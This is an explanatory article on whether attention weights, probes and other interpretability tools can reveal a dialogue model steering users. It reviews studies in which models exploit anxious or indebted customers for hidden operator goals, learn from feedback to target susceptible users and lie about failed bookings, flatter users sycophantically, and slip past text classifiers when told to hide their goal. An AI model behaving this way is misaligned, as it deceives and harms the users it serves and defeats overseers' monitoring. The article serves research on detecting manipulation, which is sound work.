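# Can Attention Patterns Reveal When a Dialogue Model Is Steering a User?

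## What steering is and what attention weights are

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold conversations. It takes the conversation so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all dialogue models are transformers, which use units called attention heads to carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Each head computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much one position draws on each earlier position. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these weights, and a heat map of them appears to show what information the model was using as it wrote. This makes them an obvious place to look for signs that a chatbot is manipulating its user.

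### An assistant on commission

Suppose the company that runs a shopping assistant earns a share of every sale, and the assistant has instructions to sell that the customer never sees. A customer asks about a winter coat and mentions feeling very anxious about the expense. The assistant replies that the coat is a good choice, that stock is nearly gone, and that ordering tonight would settle the matter.

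A detector could target any of three things. The first is influence, meaning whether the reply changed what the customer believed or did. The second is manipulative wording, in this case the appeal to scarcity, which anybody with the transcript can find. The third is manipulative intent, an internal state that makes the model choose its words because of their hidden effect on the user.

A model's use of manipulative cues should be measured separately from its influence on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for this. The study put 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through decisions about public policy, money or health. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro under instructions to pursue a covert goal using manipulative cues, some talked to the same model with only the covert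 goal, and the rest read static cards. The list of eight cues included false urgency or scarcity. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the instructions asked for cues, against 8.8% when they did not, but the two sets of instructions influenced participants about equally. In finance and health, the explicit instructions had a stronger effect on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though this is only a correlation.

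Wording and intent can also differ. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the coat example on 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended by default, then made the other option the operator's hidden goal. Some customers wrote "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight", and others wrote that they felt calm. Fourteen models pushed the goal, and 12 of them used disclosed distress or money trouble to do it. In the nine open models, an openly stated goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

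Jiang and colleagues then trained text classifiers on the conversations and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). The classifiers scored about 0.90 at separating exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, even when the assistant was told to hide its goal. Under the same instructions, they scored only 0.53 to 0.61 at telling whether an operator's goal lay behind a sales push. Adding hidden-goal examples to the training data raised that score to 0.84 on the commercial models, so a hidden goal leaves some trace in the text. But an operator's goal is a line in a prompt, which is not the same as an internal state of the model. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, received the same line and pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

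### Defining manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the proposed definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, so an assistant's sales commission counts as an incentive only if somebody trained the assistant on its sales. A system has intent if one can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them, and Carroll and colleagues use it as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Harm is the most contested axis, because people disagree about which changes in a person are bad.

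Falsehood is not on the list. Somebody who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention real recent crashes, and the coat may really be nearly sold out. Covertness has exceptions too: *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, whose targets often see exactly what is going on. A workable definition has to leave room for both cases. Steering a user, from here on, means influencing what the user believes or does toward an end that the user does not know about or would not endorse. (Interpretability researchers also say "steering" when they add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The name for that here is activation addition.)

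Carroll and colleagues found no agreed way to measure intent, and suggested that tools for reading a model's internals might help. Measuring intent is the main reason to look inside the model, because we can study influence through experiments on people and wording from a transcript.

### The 2024 feedback experiment

A model can learn to steer without anyone instructing it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage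 them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy), it scored the same as before training.

Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. A booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing had learned to lie to users that their bookings had gone through. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. They also had the therapy model write out its reasoning, which almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a model's stated reasoning may not be reliable evidence of its intent.

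All of these users were simulated, and the model was small even for 2024, but a related problem soon affected real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model was sycophantic toward users in general, and OpenAI did not report that it targeted susceptible ones. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues measured such targeting in a model that had no special training for it and needed only a sentence from the operator.

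### How a head computes its weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to this vector. An attention head multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, the query, key and value. The query represents the kind of information relevant to the position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value represents the content the head copies if another position attends to this one.

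To compute the output at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including *i*. It divides each product by the square root of the key length $d_k$, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and would push nearly all the weight onto one position. The results are the scores. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

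$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of position *i* on position *j*, and $z_i$ is the weighted sum of values that the head passes on. The weights from one position sum to 1. The table of all these weights for one head on one text is the head's attention pattern.

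Suppose the assistant is about to write "gone" in "stock is nearly gone", and one head can draw on only three earlier tokens, "anxious", "coat" and "stock", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head passes on 0.67 of the value vector at "anxious", 0.24 of the one at "coat" and 0.09 of the one at "stock". If the score of "anxious" rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The weight on "coat" falls by about half although nothing about "coat" has changed, because each weight is a share of a total that also depends on the other tokens.

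Attention weights determine only where the content comes from. In the usual division, described in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), queries and keys control where a head attends, while the value matrix and an output matrix control what it writes into the residual stream. A large weight on a very short value vector therefore moves almost nothing. After the attention heads, each layer also applies a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes information within a position, whereas attention moves it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). By the middle layers, earlier heads have copied other content into the vector at "anxious", so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on that word.

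Models also produce a great many attention weights. The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 patterns for every text. For a 200-token conversation, that is about 20 million weights. Someone who searches them for a head that gives high weight to "anxious" will very probably find one.

The meaning of such a find is less clear. Attention weights cover only text that already exists, because the model sets the weight on any later position to zero, while steering concerns an effect on a reader who has not yet read the reply. The model may represent a forecast of that reader's reaction somewhere in its vectors. A weight could then show that a head drew on the position that holds the forecast, but not what the forecast was or that the model chose its words to bring it about. A considerate assistant would also draw on "anxious",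 in order to reassure the user. The classifiers of Jiang and colleagues, which worked from the text itself, missed more exploitation in replies to vulnerable customers, possibly for a similar reason, since comforting and pressuring sentences may share most of their words.

### Four instruments

Attention is the instrument that needs the least extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that it "could yield more interpretable models", and noticed heads whose patterns followed the grammar of a sentence. A more specific reason to use attention for steering is that the weights describe relations between a reply and what came before it, and whether a sentence exploits a disclosure depends on how the two relate. Jiang and colleagues showed this dependence by swapping the customer's disclosure for its opposite and keeping the reply. On the replies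 whose label flipped with the swap, a classifier given only the reply was at chance, while one given both sides was right 96% of the time.

Gradient attribution measures how much a small change in each input token's vector would raise or lower a chosen output, such as the probability of "gone" after "stock is nearly". Tokens with larger effects get larger scores. Unlike an attention weight, the score refers to a particular output and accounts for every path through the network, including those through the MLPs. But it describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as deleting the word "anxious".

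A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, which are its internal vectors. The researcher collects activations from conversations with known labels, such as whether the assistant was on commission, and fits one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses the information or that the label captures the intended property. This probe, for example, might have learned only that the word "commission" appears in the prompt.

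Causal interventions change part of the computation and observe what happens to the output. In ablation, the researcher removes a head's contribution, or replaces it with an average, and checks whether the assistant still writes the line about stock. Activation patching uses two runs, for instance one with an anxious customer and one with a calm customer, and the researcher copies a head's output from the calm run into the anxious run. If the line about stock becomes much less likely, that head carries some of the anxiety's effect. Sun and colleagues, who study models that are themselves the target of persuasion, measure this with a restoration score, which is the average gain in the probability of the correct answer when a component is restored to the value it had without the persuasive text. Other parts of the network sometimes compensate for a patched component and hide its importance.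 Even a clean result about what produced the words does not by itself show that the model produced them for their effect on the customer.

### Explanations and detectors

A heat-map with "anxious" in bright red offers a convincing explanation of the commission assistant's behavior, but that explanation may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model would not need one. They treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. One way to test that claim is erasure, which means deleting the words marked as important and checking whether the output changes. Researchers had been arguing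 since 2019 over whether attention weights hold up under tests of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, so they called for judging faithfulness by degree. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

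An unfaithful signal can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights don't explain how the model reached its answer, but a user who learns the pattern knows when to trust it. Attention weights could likewise help detect steering without explaining it. If some head attends heavily to the customer's worries whenever the assistant is about to apply pressure, its weights predict the pressure, even if ablating the head would change nothing.

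Prediction may be enough for a platform that screens millions of chats, but a detector with a good AUROC can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose one reply in a hundred steers, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Only about one flag in twelve is then correct. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when they tested detectors that use only the text of replies. False alarms outnumber the real cases unless they are extremely rare.

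A detector that relies on a by-product of steering also fails when the by-product is absent. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an operator's goal, and the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.95 on open models with openly stated goals. When the operator added an instruction to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC on the same models fell to 0.61.

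## The 2019 experiments on attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers often showed attention heat-maps beside a model's predictions and treated the highlighted words as the model's reasons. Three papers that year tested this practice, all using text classifiers (models that assign a label to a text) with only one or two attention layers.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights should have two properties if they faithfully explain a prediction. Words with high weights should also count as important on other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

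Jain and Wallace's main model has three parts. A recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Because the recurrent network carries information along as it reads, the vector for any word can hold information from the whole text. For comparison, they also trained a version without recurrence, in which each vector depends on only one word. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, reading comprehension questions and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other.

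One of the film reviews ends by calling the film "a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map of its attention weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then found a second set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

### Rank correlations

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient attribution and by leave-one-out score, which is the change in the prediction after deleting one word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of words and counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

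$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The table shows average values for seven of the datasets. A range covers the averages for the different classes in a dataset.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
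|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital summaries, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
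| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the recurrent models, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Part of this could be noise, because tau counts the order of hundreds of unimportant words as well as the few that matter. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was much higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores on every dataset except SNLI. Jain and Wallace accepted that neither measure is a ground truth, that nobody has established how high the correlation should be, and that attention might still pick out the same top few words.

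The last column suggests a reason for the weak agreement. The attention layer works the same way in both models, but its weights match the gradients far better when each vector represents a single word. In the recurrent model, a heat map colours the word "was" according to the weight on a vector that may contain information from most of the review.

### Shuffled weights and alternative patterns

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the "waste of time" review. In many texts across the datasets, shuffling made little difference even though one word held a large share of the attention. In the diabetes summaries, however, shuffling changed the prediction a lot when the model had predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words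 that nearly settle the diagnosis.

They then searched directly for alternative patterns. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between patterns by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and about 0.69 for patterns that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence near the maximum. Finding them was only slightly harder when the original attention was concentrated on a few words, and the patients with predicted diabetes were again the exception.

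The arithmetic of the final layer explains why such patterns are easy to find. In a two-class model, the final layer multiplies the weighted sum of vectors by a vector of its own, $\theta$, and squashes the result into a probability. The order of these steps does not matter, so one can also score each word's vector first and then average the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

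Here $h_t$ is the vector at word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the verdict on the film so widely that "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. Then the output is 0.01 whether all the weight is on "waste", all on "was", or split between them. Other weights can produce nearly the same output even when the scores differ, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and their 179 weights only need to add up to 1 and give roughly the same weighted average score.

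Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat-map cannot show that a model made its prediction because it attended to particular words, since the model would have made the same prediction with a very different heat-map. They acknowledged two weaknesses in this argument. The trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights, and a prediction might have several good explanations.

### Zeroing the highest weights

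Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter most to the final layer, not whether they identify important words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the first models described here, the last attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer.

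Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, reprints the results. Zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the label for 9.2% of the Yahoo questions, 10.3% of the Amazon reviews, 10.4% of the Yelp reviews and 14.4% of the IMDB reviews. Zeroing a random one changed it for 1.8% to 5.4%, depending on the dataset. The sentence with the highest weight therefore matters more than most, but in over 85% of cases the label stayed the same without it. One likely reason is that several sentences can each be enough to determine the label, as when a question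 about sport mentions sport more than once.

Because removing a single attention weight so rarely changed the label, Serrano and Smith next removed items one after another until it changed. A good ranking of importance should change the label after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient ranking. In every model with an encoder (a stage that mixes neighbouring words before the attention layer), the texts on which the gradient ranking changed the label sooner outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

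In the dissertation, Serrano checked whether the rankings differed only among tiny weights that nobody reading a heat-map would compare. Serrano measured how much of the total attention had been removed under each ranking before the decision flipped, and the differences were still substantial. In many cases, then, the gradient ranking placed a vector with much less attention ahead of vectors with considerable attention, and removing vectors in that order flipped the decision faster.

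How much the encoder mixed information between words again made a large difference. Flips came late in models whose recurrent encoder ran over the full text, much sooner when the encoder mixed only close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Two separate research groups thus found that attention weights are a fair guide to importance when each vector represents a single word, but a poor one when the vectors also carry information from the surrounding words.

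### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered Jain and Wallace a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative attention patterns. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text. This gave them great freedom in choosing the weights, but it did not show that any single model would produce the alternative patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models and two-class datasets from the original paper.

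Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The loss was larger on the hospital data, where the diabetes score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This excluded one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, because 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations of all.

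Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention varies by chance. They trained the same model with eight different random seeds and compared the attention patterns. The patterns barely changed on film-review sentences, but they varied a lot on medical summaries of patients without a diabetes diagnosis. This makes the very different patterns that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising. If two training runs produce equally good models with different heat-maps, the heat-maps cannot show what the task requires, although each may still describe its own model.

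In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights from the recurrent model and trained a small network that processed each word in isolation and combined the results according to those weights. On all four remaining datasets, the small network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself. This would not be expected if the recurrent model's weights were arbitrary.

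Finally, they trained whole models to disagree with the original one about attention while agreeing with it about predictions. The training loss for this adversary *a*, given the original model *b*, was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term grows as the two models' predictions move apart, the second rewards differences in their attention patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method must find one set of parameters that works for every text. It found such adversaries, including one on IMDB with an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model. That adversary's attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. But on most datasets, a given change in attention altered the predictions more than in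 Jain and Wallace's search, whose results Wiegreffe and Pinter called a considerable exaggeration. The exception was the film-review sentences, where the adversary could change the attention almost freely.

They then gave the adversaries' weights to the small network. The table sets the results beside those of the earlier tests.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
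| Recurrent model, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Small network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Small network, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Small network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On both film-review datasets, the adversary's weights were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinarily trained attention captures something meaningful about the words that an adversary cannot easily imitate.

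Wiegreffe and Pinter also had a more philosophical objection, under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". They argued that attention weights offer one explanation of a prediction, and that finding a second does not make the first false. Someone who wants a plausible rationale can accept several, but someone who wants to know which inputs were responsible has reason to worry if one model can produce the same prediction from very different weights. For that second purpose, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's requirement made sense. They ended by advising caution to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

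### Which findings survive

The finding of weak correlations still stands for recurrent models, because Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute it and Serrano and Smith reached a similar result by another method. The claim that very different attention can accompany the same predictions also stands, in a weaker form. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary on IMDB is better evidence for this claim than anything in the original paper, because the adversary is a working model that computes its own attention weights.

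The small network's results are weaker support for attention as explanation than they first appear. They show that the recurrent model's weights point to words that are useful for the task, but not that the recurrent model used those words. The adversary, for instance, classified IMDB reviews as well as the original did, so it must have drawn on informative words somewhere, yet its attention weights were a bad guide to them. Someone who had only the adversary and its heat-maps would have had no warning that the weights were misleading.

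A reply can have several valid explanations. If a customer tells the shopping assistant about both anxiety and debt, and either would have been enough to trigger the line about stock running out, a heat-map that highlights only the anxiety gives a true but partial reason. But the possibility of several reasons does not show that the highlighted one is among them. Testing that requires removing it, or removing several candidates together, and observing the reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (*Explainable Statute Prediction* (2025)) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, then checks the attention weights by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring the effect on the prediction.

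Their complaint about detached weights has held up better. If a test forces a model into a state it would never reach by itself, the result may reflect the test more than the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for the states those interventions create. By this standard, Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights are poor evidence, and Serrano and Smith's zeroed weights are open to some doubt despite the rescaling.

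In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a classifier can rely on words to which it assigns very little attention, so a low attention weight does not prove that a model ignored a word.

Follow-up work has mostly found that the answer depends on the model and the task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that training a model to predict masked words alongside its main task made it harder to find alternative attention patterns that left its predictions unchanged. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that attention tracks the importance of the vectors inside a model better than the importance of the input words, which fits the results on mixing. A study summarised in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found attention consistent with importance measures on tasks that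 compare two texts, and unfaithful on tasks with a single text. That would be mildly encouraging for dialogue, where a reply responds to a message, but Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 on questions about CNN articles, which also involve two texts. In 2024, Serrano described the later research, including work on transformers, as similarly mixed.

### From classifiers to dialogue models

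The mixing of information between words carries over most directly to dialogue models. They don't use the recurrent networks tested in 2019, but their dozens of layers spread information between positions in a similar way, though only forwards through the text rather than in both directions. The formula for the weights doesn't exempt them from the 2019 findings either, since Jain and Wallace got broadly comparable results with the dot-product attention that transformers use.

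The problem of redundancy also applies to dialogue models, and conversation probably makes it worse. By the third reply, the assistant on commission has its hidden instructions in the prompt and two of its own replies promoting the coat in the transcript. If a head attends strongly to the instructions and a researcher blocks that attention, the third reply may still promote the coat, because the earlier replies contain the same message.

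The argument from alternative patterns is harder to transfer to dialogue models. It worked so well in 2019 partly because a two-class model's output is a single number. A dialogue model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of tokens, and changing the weights in one layer also changes the input to every later layer, so keeping the whole output fixed is a much stricter condition. Small models already show signs of this difficulty. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling disturbed the predictions most on the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the original tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried their adversarial training on question answering and on sentence pairs, but it failed to produce different attention patterns. However, a large model has far more weights to adjust, which could make alternative patterns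 easier to find. The 2019 results therefore do not settle whether a dialogue model could write the same reply with very different attention.

The test with equal weights means something different in a transformer. The recurrent classifiers could pass information between words without attention. In a transformer, information can move between positions only through attention, so the model as a whole needs it, although an individual head may still be dispensable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early ablation studies in which the heads with the highest attention weights were often not the ones that mattered most.

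Decision flips do not carry over to models that write text. A classifier with five labels changes its answer only when something important has changed, but Serrano and Smith pointed out that almost any disturbance could alter the next word a text model writes. A change from "stock is nearly gone" to "stock is almost gone" would count as a flip. Researchers who study generated text usually hold the reply fixed and measure how much its probability falls when they remove part of the input.

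### Newer tests on models that write text

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used this measure on instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They wanted to know which parts of a text had influenced a given sentence of the reply. They counted a passage as influential if blocking all attention to it made the sentence less probable.

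Averaging the attention weights over all heads, the obvious way to use attention here, worked badly on Phi-3.5-mini. When asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, the model correctly answered 21 yards and listed the three distances (27, 21 and 25 yards), but the averaged attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Individual heads varied widely. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those three numbers, while others concentrated on parts of the text with no apparent connection to the answer.

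Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how far to trust each head. They gave a passage *s* the score

$$w_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the sentence, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a coefficient for that head. To fit the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and chose the values that best predicted the resulting changes in probability. On new texts, the scores were about as accurate as methods that perform many removals for every single sentence, and better than a gradient baseline. They were also cheap, taking less than half the time of one ordinary pass through the model. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution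 Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, using the attention of every head to predict what would happen if the model could not see a given region.

This is the best case so far for attention as evidence about a generated reply, and it shows that the answer to the 2019 dispute can depend on how the weights are used. The raw weights were unreliable, as Jain and Wallace would have expected, but they contained enough information to predict the effects of removal once the heads were calibrated against measured effects. The accuracy comes from that calibration, which covers only the kind of influence that was measured. A high score for "anxious" would mean that the sentence about stock was less likely without that word, but a sentence written to comfort the customer could get the same score.

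Dangal and Shakya (2026) report a less favourable result in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They tested four small text-generating models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2, to see whether paying more attention to punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" improves predictions, as it should if these tokens help a model keep track of earlier context. They added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of these tokens in every head. The largest bonus raised average attention to them by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over long ones, and the larger LLaMA seemed to get worse, though that finding rests on two runs. Inserting extra commas at likely clause boundaries helped several of the models, so Dangal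 and Shakya concluded that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment is closer to today's dialogue models than anything from 2019, since it intervenes inside transformers that predict the next token. But the conclusion is broader than the evidence. A rise of 16% to 24% is small beside Jain and Wallace's shuffling, which could move nearly all of the weight, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only for tokens five positions away. They also looked at average improvement, so gains and losses on different texts could cancel out. In a test of recalling names from earlier in a text, OPT-1.3B beat the smaller LLaMA by 84% to 58.5% at a distance of 80 tokens. They present this as the opposite of what one would expect from attention, but attention also fades more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B, so the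 result seems to fit the view that attention matters for recall.

Both studies found little value in attention averaged over a whole model. Dangal and Shakya applied the same bonus to every head, so they could not have detected a few heads whose attention has a strong effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the useful information lies in such differences between heads.

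## Attention sinks and value vectors

In many heads of most dialogue models, the first token of the text receives more attention than any other. This token is often only a marker that opens every text, so it holds no information about the conversation. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. Sinks dominate raw heat maps and are the clearest case of a large attention weight that moves very little information.

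### The first four tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the sink while trying to reduce the memory that long chats use. A model stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the chat. An obvious fix is to keep only the vectors of the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping 1,024 tokens at a time. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

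The opening words of a book can hardly matter much to a sentence thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was only 5.60. The model depended on having tokens at the start to attend to, but almost any tokens would work.

They attributed this to the softmax function. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them.

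The first token often receives most of a head's attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that its average weight was above 0.8 in 46% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of the 5,120 heads in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B model. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 0.3 and short texts of 64 tokens, and found a sink in 99% of the heads of Llama-3-8B, both before and after its training as a chat model. Even strings of random tokens produced a sink in 91% of the base model's heads. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes first-token sinks as common in language models.

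### Weight times value

The output matrix acts on the whole weighted sum of value vectors, so one can also apply it to each value vector first. Each token then contributes its attention weight times a transformed value vector, $f(x_j)$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

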